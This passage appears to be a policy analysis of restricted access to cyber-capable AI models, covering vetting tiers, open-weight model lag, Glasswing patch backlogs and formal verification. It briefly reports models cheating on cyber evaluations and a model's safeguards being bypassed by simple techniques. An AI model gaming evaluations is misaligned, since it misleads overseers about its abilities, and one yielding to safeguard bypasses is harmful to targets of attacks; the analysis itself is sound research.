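Independent researchers can get Anthropic's Defense Access, which includes its strongest models and covers checking whether a flaw is real. They cannot apply for Red Team Access, so they may still be blocked when they try to develop an exploit. At OpenAI their position seems to have worsened. In August the company offered both Daybreak tiers, Blue and Red, to approved individuals, but its help page now reserves Red for organisations, with a few exceptions. Riley reported in November that OpenAI was extending early access to Astra to individual researchers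 through Blue. But under the rules on the help page, a Blue member gets reduced refusals on GPT-6 Astra only inside the account of an organisation approved for Red, so a researcher working alone can use the model but gets the same refusals as everyone else.

Volunteer maintainers, such as those of the image library, can also apply to Anthropic as individuals. They need a paid plan, and on the cheapest one the Mythos models cost extra. Some open-source contributors are known only by a pseudonym and would have to show an AI company their passport. For a volunteer who wants to check one library twice a year, applying may not be worth the effort.

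The companies can help these people by giving them results instead of access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest risk arises when users can steer a model directly. If a product returns only a patch or a security alert, its users cannot ask it for an exploit. Anthropic's Claude Security works roughly this way, running Mythos 5 on a customer's own code and returning a list of flaws with suggested repairs. OpenAI's partners offer a similar arrangement. According to OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*, the partner keeps access to the model while the customer receives the partner's services.

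This arrangement reduces both errors, because a company can serve many more defenders without giving each of them a tool for attack. The provider still has to check that customers submit only code they are entitled to examine, because a list of flaws in someone else's code is valuable to an attacker. The arrangement suits repair better than attack testing, where the tester needs to choose each step.

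### Choosing winners in the security industry

When AI companies decide which security firms get their best models, they also influence which firms win customers. CyberMaterial reports that in June, OpenAI gave an updated GPT-5.5-Cyber to only about 30 partners. OpenAI's *Daybreak Defense Network* advertises the products that Cisco, Check Point and other established firms are building with the company's models. A newcomer without that access may have a worse product for reasons unrelated to its own work.

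Security firms treat admission as an advantage. *ArmorCode gets verified Claude access for cyber defence* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports one firm's acceptance into Anthropic's programme as business news. Escape, which sells automated attack testing, announced its admission and said that developing offensive tools is "the whole platform." For a firm like Escape, losing access could threaten its main product.

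The AI companies also compete with the firms they vet. Anthropic sells Claude Security, and OpenAI sells Daybreak tools. Anthropic put Mythos 5 into Claude Security on 21 August, when the model was still "coming soon" to its partners' defensive products. Shao describes security as an important way for OpenAI to increase its sales to businesses. This competition gives the companies a reason to reject rivals to protect their own sales, but it doesn't show that any company has done so.

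The charge is somewhat weaker than it was in the spring, when Glasswing members were the only outsiders with Mythos Preview. Anthropic now accepts individuals and sets no default limit on how many people an organisation can enrol for Defense Access. It has also published fairly specific evidence requirements, so a rejected testing firm can often work out what it lacks. OpenAI's criteria are vaguer. They include an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem," which Cisco can demonstrate more easily than a new firm with three employees can.

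Both companies also fund help for defenders who could not pay for it. Anthropic's Defender Advantage Fund offers $35 million in credits to organisations that help secure open-source software. The company has since added the free OSS Scanner and a programme that sends its engineers to help protect power, water and transport systems (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI has promised $1 billion in subsidised Daybreak access over six months for local governments, infrastructure operators, community banks, nonprofits and others.

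These programmes do more to address the complaint that only rich organisations can defend themselves than the complaint about competition. Credits pay for the company's own models, so they also bring it new users. Anthropic's first grants go to a small number of organisations that work with maintainers, rather than to individual maintainers. A free scan for a volunteer project does not help a small testing firm that cannot get Red Team Access.

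The charge of choosing winners is therefore weak for ordinary defence, where access is now fairly open, and stronger for attack testing and security products. Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt its less restricted models, while OpenAI directs firms that want to serve customers to its partner programme. Both rules have good safety reasons, since each additional firm that passes on access gives attackers another possible way in. But a rejected firm can only ask the same company to reconsider, even when that company sells a competing product. An independent reviewer could hear such appeals without making the requirements easier for attackers to meet.

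## How long does a restriction hold?

Vetting can keep an attacker away from a restricted model, but not from an equally good model that somebody else releases. A restriction is therefore useful only as long as the developer keeps its lead. Researchers estimate that lead by giving many models the same tests and counting the months until an open-weight model matches the score of a closed one, whose weights the developer keeps private.

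### Short tasks, cyber ranges and time horizons

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models in two ways. One uses short, self-contained tasks in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a target system. These range from tasks suited to a data analyst who knows little about security to tasks that require a specialist with at least ten years' experience.

The other is a cyber range, a simulated network on which the model attempts a whole attack. The model starts with access to the network and has to plan and carry out a long series of steps. One range is The Last Ones, the 32-step company network that Mythos Preview was the first model to take over. AISI scores models on it by how many steps they complete.

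AISI converts scores on the short tasks into a time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes at a set reliability. It measures length by the time an expert would need. AISI timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. From a model's success rates across all the tasks, it works out the length at which the model would succeed 80 per cent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older Anthropic model, that length was 16 minutes, so the model would solve about four in five tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. The model itself may have taken more or less time.

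Each model can use at most 2.5 million tokens (fragments of text) per task. Without this cap, the best models solve so many tasks that AISI cannot calculate a horizon for them. The cap makes old and new models comparable, but the horizons understate what an attacker who can pay for more tokens could achieve.

### How fast the best models improve

In February 2026 AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of 8 months. The newer estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Results from METR, a research non-profit that measures time horizons for software engineering, imply a doubling time of 4.2 months.

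Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above the trend. AISI cannot tell how far above, because its longest task takes an expert 12 hours and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 did the same for five. AISI doesn't know whether the two models were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, measured time horizons using 291 tasks and ten professional security experts. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, it found that horizons had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. The best models it tested, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, had horizons of about three hours. Lyptus set the reliability at 50 per cent, which gives longer horizons than AISI's 80 per cent, so the two sets of horizons are not comparable. The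 doubling times are at least roughly comparable, and both are around half a year or less.

### The lag of open-weight models

In July 2026 AISI published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, its first comparison of open-weight and closed models. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best models of four months earlier. V4-Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, matched a closed model that was five months older.

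On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI therefore put the lag at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. AISI thought it had slightly underestimated the open-weight models, because it had not tried to get their best possible performance. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, also judged GLM-5.2's cyber skills similar to those of Opus 4.6. Lyptus found a lag of 5.7 months for open models in general.

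A lag on the short tasks implies a difference in ability. If the horizon doubles every 4.7 months, a four-month lag means that the best closed model's horizon is 2^(4/4.7), or about 1.8, times as long as the best open-weight model's. When the closed model can handle tasks that take an expert three hours, the open-weight model can handle tasks that take about an hour and 40 minutes. For a lag of 6 to 10 months, the factor is 2.4 to 4.4. Open-weight models have therefore narrowed the gap in ability as well as in time, unless progress in closed models has sped up since April. With a doubling time of three months, a four-month lag would mean a factor of 2.5.

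The factor measures how much better the defenders' tools are at a given moment, but how long a restriction lasts depends on the lag in months between closed and open-weight models. An attacker who needs a particular ability, such as building browser exploits, gets it once an open-weight model reaches that level, no matter how far closed models have advanced by then.

The seven-month figure can't be used in this calculation because it comes from a cyber range. AISI scores ranges by completed steps, and there is no evidence that the number of steps doubles every 4.7 months. In May it had only two ranges, too few to estimate a time horizon. AISI also considers the ranges weaker evidence about the lag than its larger set of short tasks. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, but its score cannot show whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or could not sustain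 a long plan.

### Measurements since July

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model on 16 July. According to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the model beat GLM-5.2 but remained far behind the best US models. It reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 28.5 for the leading models, though it completed the test once in ten attempts. On the test of 41 browser flaws in which Mythos Preview had stood out, the leading models exploited 20 flaws on average to run code of their own choosing, while Kimi K3 did not manage this with any.

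Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* gives a more favourable comparison. At the end of 2025, every publicly tested model scored zero on CyScenarioBench, a set of long operations that Anthropic later used to test its access tiers. Closed models solved their first tasks in early 2026, and Kimi K3 did so a few months later. Irregular thinks open-weight models now fall short mainly in reliability over long operations, and less in security knowledge.

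Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch AI's index, which combines many cyber tests, and finds that GLM-5.3 performs at the level the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

The newest result, from 8 December, is AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which compares Moonshot's next model with Mythos 5 on three new ranges with stronger security measures than the old ones. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights in November. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Kimi completed the attack on the easiest range in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once, while Mythos 5 came close but never finished. Neither completed the hardest range.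 Ten attempts are too few to rank the models, since three successes are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent, but the results give no sign that Kimi is behind.

| Test | Open-weight model | Closed models it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| AISI, The Last Ones | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 months |
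| Lyptus, short tasks (The Decoder) | Open models in general | Closed models in general | 5.7 months |
| Epoch AI's index (Barry) | GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Best closed models of the time | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, new ranges | Kimi K3.1 Pro (October 2026, weights November) | Mythos 5 | 4 to 5 months |

AISI concludes that the gap has broadly held. But it grows whenever a closed model jumps ahead, as in April, and shrinks when the next strong open-weight model comes out. The lag also covers only released models, so a government or company that keeps its best model to itself may be closer behind than the table suggests.

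Test scores can also overstate a model's ability. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that GLM-5.3 succeeded at multistage attacks in Irregular's tests but broke its instructions in a separate evaluation. AISI found cheating in all of its own cyber evaluations, so the problem is not limited to open-weight models. Cheating distorts the measured lag between two models if one gains more from it than the other.

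### Rivals, prices, copying and theft

Attackers do not have to wait for an open-weight model if a rival company sells access to an equally capable one. GPT-5.5 came out in the same month as Mythos Preview, and some people considered the two equal. Epoch AI explains that these people were comparing GPT-5.5 with an early version of Mythos Preview, which was weaker than the version Anthropic gave its partners.

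That lead soon narrowed. In June OpenAI made GPT-5.5-Cyber more capable, and it beat Mythos 5 on key tests, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). By August, the British and American institutes knew of four publicly released closed models that had completed The Last Ones. These advances did more to end Anthropic's lead over its competitors than to help attackers, who still had to jailbreak a model or get a false application for access approved.

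Falling prices help attackers more directly. In AISI's July comparison, a full-length run on a range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. An attacker can spend the savings on longer runs. When Lyptus raised its token limit from two million to ten million, GPT-5.3-Codex's time horizon grew from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. At Lyptus's doubling time, that gain equals about ten months of progress, which is longer than the lag.

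An attacker with a weaker model and a bigger budget might therefore keep up on some tasks. But AISI found on its ranges that newer models gain the most from extra tokens. A cheap model that keeps failing at the same step may also never finish an attack. V4-Pro did worse on The Last Ones than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best closed models.

Other developers can also copy a model's skills without its weights through distillation, which means training their own model on a stronger model's answers. Researchers at Graphistry, which tested GLM-5.2, suggested Z.ai might have distilled it from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond to a request for comment, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). The US science adviser Michael Kratsios made a similar accusation against Moonshot, and The Decoder thought Kimi K3's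 cyber results supported it. A pattern of scores is weak evidence of copying, because a developer that is behind could produce the same pattern without copying.

If the accusations are true, restricting a model also slows its imitators. They can learn only from answers they can obtain, and a developer can watch 200 vetted partners more closely than millions of customers. The protection would be partial, because imitators could still learn general coding, the basis of hacking skill, from the public models.

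Theft of the weights would end a restriction immediately and permanently, because a developer cannot shut off a stolen copy the way it can close a stolen account. No theft of Mythos weights is publicly known, but a spy agency that had them would be unlikely to disclose it, and US officials reportedly feared in June that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Early theft does the most damage, because a thief who takes the weights in the first month saves several months of waiting. By the sixth month, a thief may gain almost nothing over using a model that anyone can download for free.

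### Whether small models could find the same flaws

If small public models could already do what Mythos Preview did, the restriction protected nothing. The security company Aisle reported that such models could at least recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased. An obvious objection is that pointing a model to the relevant code removes the hard part. The model then only has to judge the faulty lines, without first working out where to look in a whole operating system.

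Results on the CyberGym test show how much such help can matter. noze's *GLM-5.3* reports that GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, succeeded on 3.45 per cent of tasks when given the least information and 17.12 per cent when given the most. The comparison is indirect because the tasks involve reproducing known flaws, not discovering new ones.

Aisle's side can reply that an attacker could have a cheap model check every part of a program in turn, and so reach the faulty lines without a hint. The attacker would then have to deal with false alarms. Suppose the image library has 2,000 functions (separate blocks of code), only one of them flawed, and a small model wrongly flags 5 per cent of the sound ones. It would raise about 100 false alarms, and someone would have to sort through them to find the real flaw.

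A model that can build exploits can do much of this checking itself, because a working exploit proves that the flaw is real. Epoch AI thinks this partly explains why Cloudflare, one of Anthropic's partners, saw few false alarms from Mythos Preview.

Small models are therefore most useful to teams with the people and software to sort the models' results. Aisle is such a team. In June it said that its own system of AI agents outperformed Mythos in several tests, though it sells security services and so has a commercial interest in the claim. The claim makes it likely that well-equipped attackers could find some of the same flaws without Mythos Preview. It provides little evidence about unskilled attackers, or about building exploits, where Mythos Preview's lead was clearest.

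### Anthropic's forecast and what happened

On 2 June Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have models of Mythos's class within 6 to 12 months, or December at the earliest. On 29 September its researchers wrote that such models "have now arrived." *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Z.ai's model could build complete exploits by itself in tests. Simple techniques got past its safeguards 64 to 100 per cent of the time, but failed against Claude models with safeguards.

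Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 on cyber tasks and at first gave access only to selected security partners, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The partners' head start lasted only weeks before Z.ai published the weights. Ament, Edelman and Barry later used the model to attack six recent releases of Firefox, as described in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (2026). The model built a working attack from fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users, using about $1,000 of computing.

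It is less certain that GLM-5.3 equals Mythos Preview. The AI researcher Lambert (2026) thinks it does "by all measures" in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* Epoch AI's index suggests otherwise. If GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind closed models when it came out in August, it matched those of about January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. Anthropic's commercial interest in closed models is another reason for caution.

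Kimi K3.1 Pro removes most of this doubt, because it matched Mythos 5, which is modestly better than Mythos Preview, on AISI's new ranges. Counted from 7 April, the restriction on Mythos Preview's abilities held for less than five months if GLM-5.3 equalled Mythos Preview, and for about seven if Kimi K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to do so. Alex Stamos's April estimate of six months, which was about finding flaws, falls in between. The first open-weight model of this class arrived a few weeks to three months before the earliest date Anthropic had forecast. But Anthropic's forecast was about many companies, and it may still prove right for them.

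Anthropic was right that others might release such models without effective safeguards. Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of AISI's tasks, and each successful attack cost about $42. It is less clear how much the delay helped. Lambert had argued that publishing Mythos's weights in April would have accelerated existing trouble but not suddenly raised risk to a new level. At the end of October, after a wave of serious flaws had come to light, he largely stood by this but admitted he was nervous about it.

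Developers that hold back a model now can expect a similar delay. Martin reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre thinks open-weight models will probably match today's best closed ones in 2027. With a lag of 4 to 7 months, that would happen between April and July. Partners who get a restricted model today would be wise to plan for four months.

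## Does a head start lead to repaired software?

A lead of four to seven months protects people only if maintainers repair their software in that time and owners install the repairs. Project Glasswing is the largest attempt so far to use such a lead. Anthropic reports that its partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws in four months. In November, VulnCheck, a security company that tracks which flaws attackers exploit, counted 217 fixes in Anthropic's public records. Both numbers can be accurate because they cover different software and different stages of repair.

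### From a suspicion to a patch

Suppose Anthropic runs a model on the image library, and the output suggests that a file with a false picture size can corrupt memory. This is a candidate, which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that Claude produced, before anyone has checked it. One of six outside security firms then tries to reproduce the problem, judges how serious it is and writes a report for the volunteers who maintain the library. The volunteers have to confirm the flaw, write a patch and release it.

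Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard with the number of open-source findings at each stage. It covers flaws that Mythos Preview and other Claude models found between 1 November 2025 and 2 November 2026.

| Stage | Findings by 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without outside review | 3,225 |
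| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

Most findings are waiting for a person to check them. Outside firms had not reviewed 31,590 of the candidates, and Anthropic had sent only about a tenth of that number straight to maintainers. The firms had also confirmed about 4,100 more flaws than they had reported. Some of these were duplicates or already known, but Anthropic acknowledges that many were real flaws it lacked the capacity to report.

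Maintainers have a backlog too. They had received 5,087 reports and patched 629 of the flaws, about one in eight. In May, Techzine reported that maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 high- and critical-severity flaws Anthropic had reported to them, and that some had asked the company to slow down. Patching such a flaw took two weeks on average, though that figure presumably leaves out flaws still waiting for a patch.

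The backlog has grown quickly since 22 May. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) shows that by then Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws in 281 projects, and maintainers had patched 97 of them. Over the next five and a half months, maintainers received about 650 reports a month and released about 100 patches a month. At that pace, they would need nearly four years to patch the remaining 4,458 flaws, even if no new reports arrived.

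The actual backlog is probably smaller, because some of the unreviewed reports will turn out to be wrong and maintainers will decide that some real flaws are not worth fixing. Maintainers may also speed up, but they would have to work many times faster to clear the backlog within a lead of four to seven months.

Models find flaws much faster than this. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them high severity, almost a fifth of the number of high-severity flaws it fixed in all of 2025. Mozilla has paid security staff, but the volunteers in the image library example would have to handle a similar burst of reports in their spare time.

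### Two accounts of Project Glasswing

Critics and supporters of Glasswing often quote figures that cannot be compared directly.

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 129,000 | Verified flaws that some Glasswing partners reported in a survey, April to July 2026 |
| 5,500 | Verified flaws from Anthropic's open-source scanning, April to October 2026 |
| 37,966 | Open-source candidates, most of them unchecked |
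| 7,349 | Entries in Anthropic's public ledger, including some that do not yet name the project or the flaw |
| 217 | Ledger entries marked as fixed, by VulnCheck's count |
| 629 | Open-source flaws that maintainers have patched, as far as Anthropic knows |

The 129,000 flaws are probably mostly in the partners' own products and systems, which outsiders cannot inspect. The Hacker News reports that more than 33,000 of the verified flaws, including those from open-source scanning, have so far been rated high or critical. Because only some partners answered the survey, Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. That estimate would be right if the other partners found flaws at a similar or higher rate, but partners with impressive results may have been more likely to answer.

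The survey provides very little information about repairs. Todd points out that fewer than half of the partners who answered disclosed how many flaws they had patched. A company that repairs its own online service may never announce it, so the partners could have fixed most of the 129,000 flaws or very few of them. If Anthropic wants to show that the head start worked, it needs to collect and publish the number of flaws patched.

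Patrick Garrity, a VulnCheck researcher who has followed Glasswing since its launch, calls the results of its open-source work "a staggering failure" in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Between 8 September and 2 November, Anthropic added 11,813 findings to its total, while the number marked as fixed in its ledger rose by 15, from 202 to 217.

Anthropic's dashboard gives a better picture of the same two months. In September it listed 421 patched flaws. Garrity (2026) noted at the time, in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, that this didn't match the ledger. By November the dashboard listed 629, an increase of 208. The ledger probably records fixes late. It names the affected project only when the private disclosure period ends, and Garrity could count the projects behind all 202 fixes, so the ledger may not mark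 a flaw as fixed until that period ends. VulnCheck has traced 442 CVEs to Anthropic's work. A CVE doesn't prove that a patch exists, but 442 is another sign that 217 is too low.

VulnCheck also appears to have misread the duplicates, whose number in the ledger jumped from 2 to 1,670. Garrity took the jump as a sign that other people were finding the flaws while Anthropic delayed reporting them. But Anthropic's glossary defines a duplicate as a finding that matches another of Anthropic's own findings. The company discovered that it had reported many flaws more than once and stopped counting the repeats. Better evidence for Garrity's broader worry about delay is that maintainers had patched 18 flaws before Anthropic reported them.

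Anthropic says that 94.2 per cent of reviewed findings are real, but VulnCheck asks how that rate could rise while duplicates and withdrawals multiplied. The rate includes duplicates and real flaws that maintainers will probably choose not to fix, so it measures how often the model finds a real flaw, not how often a report leads to a useful repair. It may not hold for the unreviewed candidates, because Anthropic gave priority to the flaws that looked most serious.

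The fairest measure of the open-source repairs is 629 patches for 5,087 reports. Dividing VulnCheck's 217 fixes by all 37,966 candidates gives 0.6 per cent, but maintainers have not been told about most of those candidates and could not have fixed them. The candidates still matter to the case for a head start, because a flaw awaiting review at Anthropic is no safer than one that nobody has found, and an attacker with a similar model may find it in the meantime.

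Bruce Schneier complained in the spring that almost none of the flaws had been patched. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) called Anthropic's refusal to release details "a big problem." Anthropic has since released much more about its open-source findings, but readers still have to take the partners' results on trust. In October Anthropic wrote that Glasswing had uncovered many vulnerabilities but had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

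### The work that falls on maintainers

On 8 October 2026 Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, the free service that sends a model's findings to open-source projects without human review. It did so because people had managed to check only about 6,000 of the over 29,000 candidates it had collected in six months, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). It also thought the models had become good enough to make direct reports worthwhile. Scores on CyberGym, the test of reproducing known flaws, had risen from under 20 per cent at the start of 2025 to over 85 per cent.

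Skipping the review gets a warning to maintainers sooner, but they must do the checking themselves. In some ways they are better placed to do it. An outside firm can confirm that a false picture size crashes the image library, but the maintainers know whether an attacker could supply such a file and whether they have already fixed the problem in the next version.

Anthropic tested an early version of the scanner by having penetration testers assess 97 high- and critical-severity findings from 48 projects. *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that 85 met the company's standard for disclosure, 11 were genuine but duplicated other findings or known issues, and one was invalid. Anton Arapov of OpenSSL, whose encryption software much of the internet uses, said the reports were as good as those from people and sometimes better. He especially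 valued reports with a working exploit, because an engineer could verify them right away.

Curl's maintainers had a different experience. By 9 November they had published 34 of the 45 reports they received. Of those 34, they had decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and not yet judged nine. Stenberg put the number of confirmed vulnerabilities at five, or one for every nine reports the maintainers had to read.

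Curl's results do not refute Anthropic's test. The testers looked only at findings rated high or critical, while curl received reports of every kind. Curl is also one of the most heavily checked open-source projects, so few serious flaws may remain in it. A report that maintainers reject as a vulnerability can still describe an ordinary bug worth fixing.

Still, the model seems to overstate how serious flaws are. Garrity compared the ledger entries that both Claude and the maintainers rated. Claude rated 91.5 per cent of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave 51.3 per cent those ratings. Maintainers usually deal with the most serious reports first, so inflated ratings make it harder for them to decide what to fix. Anthropic acknowledges that the scanner can overstate severity or be wrong about what counts as a threat for a given project.

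Maintainers also received many unreviewed reports outside the scanner. Poireault (2026) writes in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that Anthropic had sent nearly 5,000 such reports to maintainers who had asked for everything in bulk. By 2 November the dashboard counted only 3,225 direct reports. Removing duplicates would explain most of the difference, in which case maintainers had spent some time reading duplicate reports.

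Anthropic has tried to limit the burden on projects. It scans only projects that sign up, and they can pause the scanner or leave. They can tell Anthropic which parts of the code to test, which inputs an attacker might control and how to rate severity. An unreviewed finding has no 90-day deadline for publication, although one may start if Anthropic later confirms the flaw. According to Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026), the service is for projects that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws and want to do more.

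That condition is sensible, but it leaves out the projects that most need help. If the volunteers behind the image library cannot handle the reports they already get, getting reports faster will not help them. They need someone to write, test and release the patches. Anthropic has supported two coordinated repair efforts, Akrites and Gold Eagle. Open-source security organisations can also spend its credits on a model's help with patches, but not on paying volunteers to review them.

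### Repairs at large companies and in Linux

Organisations with paid engineers and control over their own code have repaired far more. Krebs on Security reported that Microsoft fixed over 1,400 flaws in October 2026, more than in any earlier full year, and that the company credited language models for the volume. Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in the same month. He also said that major technology providers were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

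Microsoft therefore fixed more than twice as many flaws in one month as open-source maintainers had fixed from all of Anthropic's reports. This supports Anthropic's decision to give large suppliers early access, since they can act on what a model finds. However, it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from Glasswing, because Microsoft was a partner but could also use many other models, several of which were publicly available by October. The totals also don't show how many flaws remain. A company that fixes 1,400 flaws while its models find 5,000 is still falling behind, and Microsoft could be in that position.

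Counts of fixes also depend on what each project calls a vulnerability. Curl's maintainers treat many findings as ordinary bugs that another project might list as security flaws. So a rise in one project's count is better evidence of progress than a difference between two projects' counts.

### Patches written by AI

If models can find thousands of flaws, one remedy is to have them write the patches too. The US defence research agency DARPA tested this idea in its AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025. Seven teams built systems that had to find and repair flaws without human help. The organisers planted flaws in widely used open-source software so that they could check the answers. In the final, the systems found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and produced patches for 11. DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task.

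The competition showed that even the models of 2025 could write many patches quickly and cheaply. But the teams did not have to support old versions of the software, answer complaints from users whose products stopped working, or persuade a maintainer to accept each patch. Those tasks take up much of a maintainer's time, and writing patches faster does not remove them.

A patch can also be wrong. Suppose a model repairs the image library by making it check the picture size when it opens a file. The file that used to cause the crash now fails harmlessly, so the test passes. But another part of the library may later read the size again without checking it, and an attacker could exploit that instead. Or the patch might reject every unusually large picture, which would block the attack but also stop the hospital from opening its scans. Human programmers make such mistakes too, as Project Zero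 found.

The Hacker News cites work by the software companies 1Password and Veracode as evidence that AI-written patches can create new security risks. It also reports that AI introduced a security risk in roughly 44 per cent of code-generation tasks, but this figure does not measure how often AI-written patches fail. That rate could well be lower, because a patch is usually short and the maintainer already has a test for the flaw. But a reviewer may look only for the old flaw and overlook a new one.

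Maintainers can reduce this danger by testing each patch against many variations of the original attack and by checking that normal files still open. A second model can look for ways around the patch. Someone who knows the library should still review the change before release, because a bad patch to a popular library reaches every product that uses it. This review takes time, which limits how much AI-written patches can shorten the queue.

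### Proofs that rule out whole kinds of flaw

A patch removes one mistake, and the next model may find another a few lines later. Formal verification offers a more lasting repair. A programmer states a property in mathematical terms, for example that the image library never writes outside the memory set aside for a picture. The programmer or an AI model then writes a proof that the code has this property, and a separate program checks every step. Within its stated limits, the proof covers every file, including those nobody thought to test.

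Formal verification used to take too much work for most software. Verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years. On 22 October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. In some libraries, Claude first had to patch bugs that made the properties false. Anthropic described the work in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*.

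Proofs of this kind are particularly useful when attackers have strong models. If the image library provably never writes outside its memory, a better model won't help an attacker find such a mistake in it. Proofs are also relevant to Alex Stamos's question of whether the pool of flaws is finite, because a proof removes every flaw of one kind from one piece of software, while patches remove flaws one at a time.

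The proofs also have limits. One of Anthropic's examples concerns a library for RISC-V chips, a family of processors with an open design. The proof shows that single-threaded test programs built from the library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. It does not cover larger inputs or multi-threaded programs, which do several things at once. A proof about memory also does not show that a login page admits only the right people, which is a separate property. If the programmer states the wrong property, the software can be unsafe even if the proof is correct.

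Developers must also update the proof whenever they change the code it covers. Models reduce the work this takes, and a failed proof can reveal a new mistake before release. But 123 libraries are a small part of the world's software. Many older programs would need extensive rewriting before anyone could prove much about them, so most defenders will still depend on patches for the next few years.

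### Patches that owners do not install

When the volunteers patch the image library, Anthropic's dashboard counts the flaw as patched, even though the phones and the hospital scanner are still exposed. Anthropic warns that a patch in its count may not be widely installed. The 629 patches are therefore an upper limit on how many known repairs protect every user, and the true number is probably much lower.

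Exploited vulnerabilities typically take three months to patch, according to the financial ratings company Moody's, as reported by Infosecurity Magazine in October 2026. Attackers are already using these flaws, so owners have more reason than usual to hurry. If maintainers need 90 days to release a patch and owners need another three months to install it, the flaw stays open for about six months after its discovery. That is longer than the four months a Glasswing-style partner can safely count on before open-weight models catch up.

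Attackers can also work out a flaw from its patch, as the Firefox attack built with GLM-5.3 showed. Releasing many patches in a short time therefore protects people who update quickly but exposes those who do not.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found that even state-linked attackers often got in through flaws that organisations had not patched in time, although a patch was available. In Martin's account, the centre also blames organisations that keep using products after support has ended or delay upgrades to save money. A more capable model does little to change either habit. The hospital's technicians may know that an update exists but have to wait until doctors can spare the scanner or the manufacturer confirms it is safe to install.

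The number of flaws matters less for installing updates than it does for maintainers. If one Microsoft update fixes hundreds of flaws, the hospital's only IT employee installs it once. But larger and more frequent changes are more likely to break something, so a cautious organisation may want to test them for longer. Automatic updates solve much of this problem for phones and browsers, but they are harder to use for factory machines and medical devices, which may have to run without interruption.

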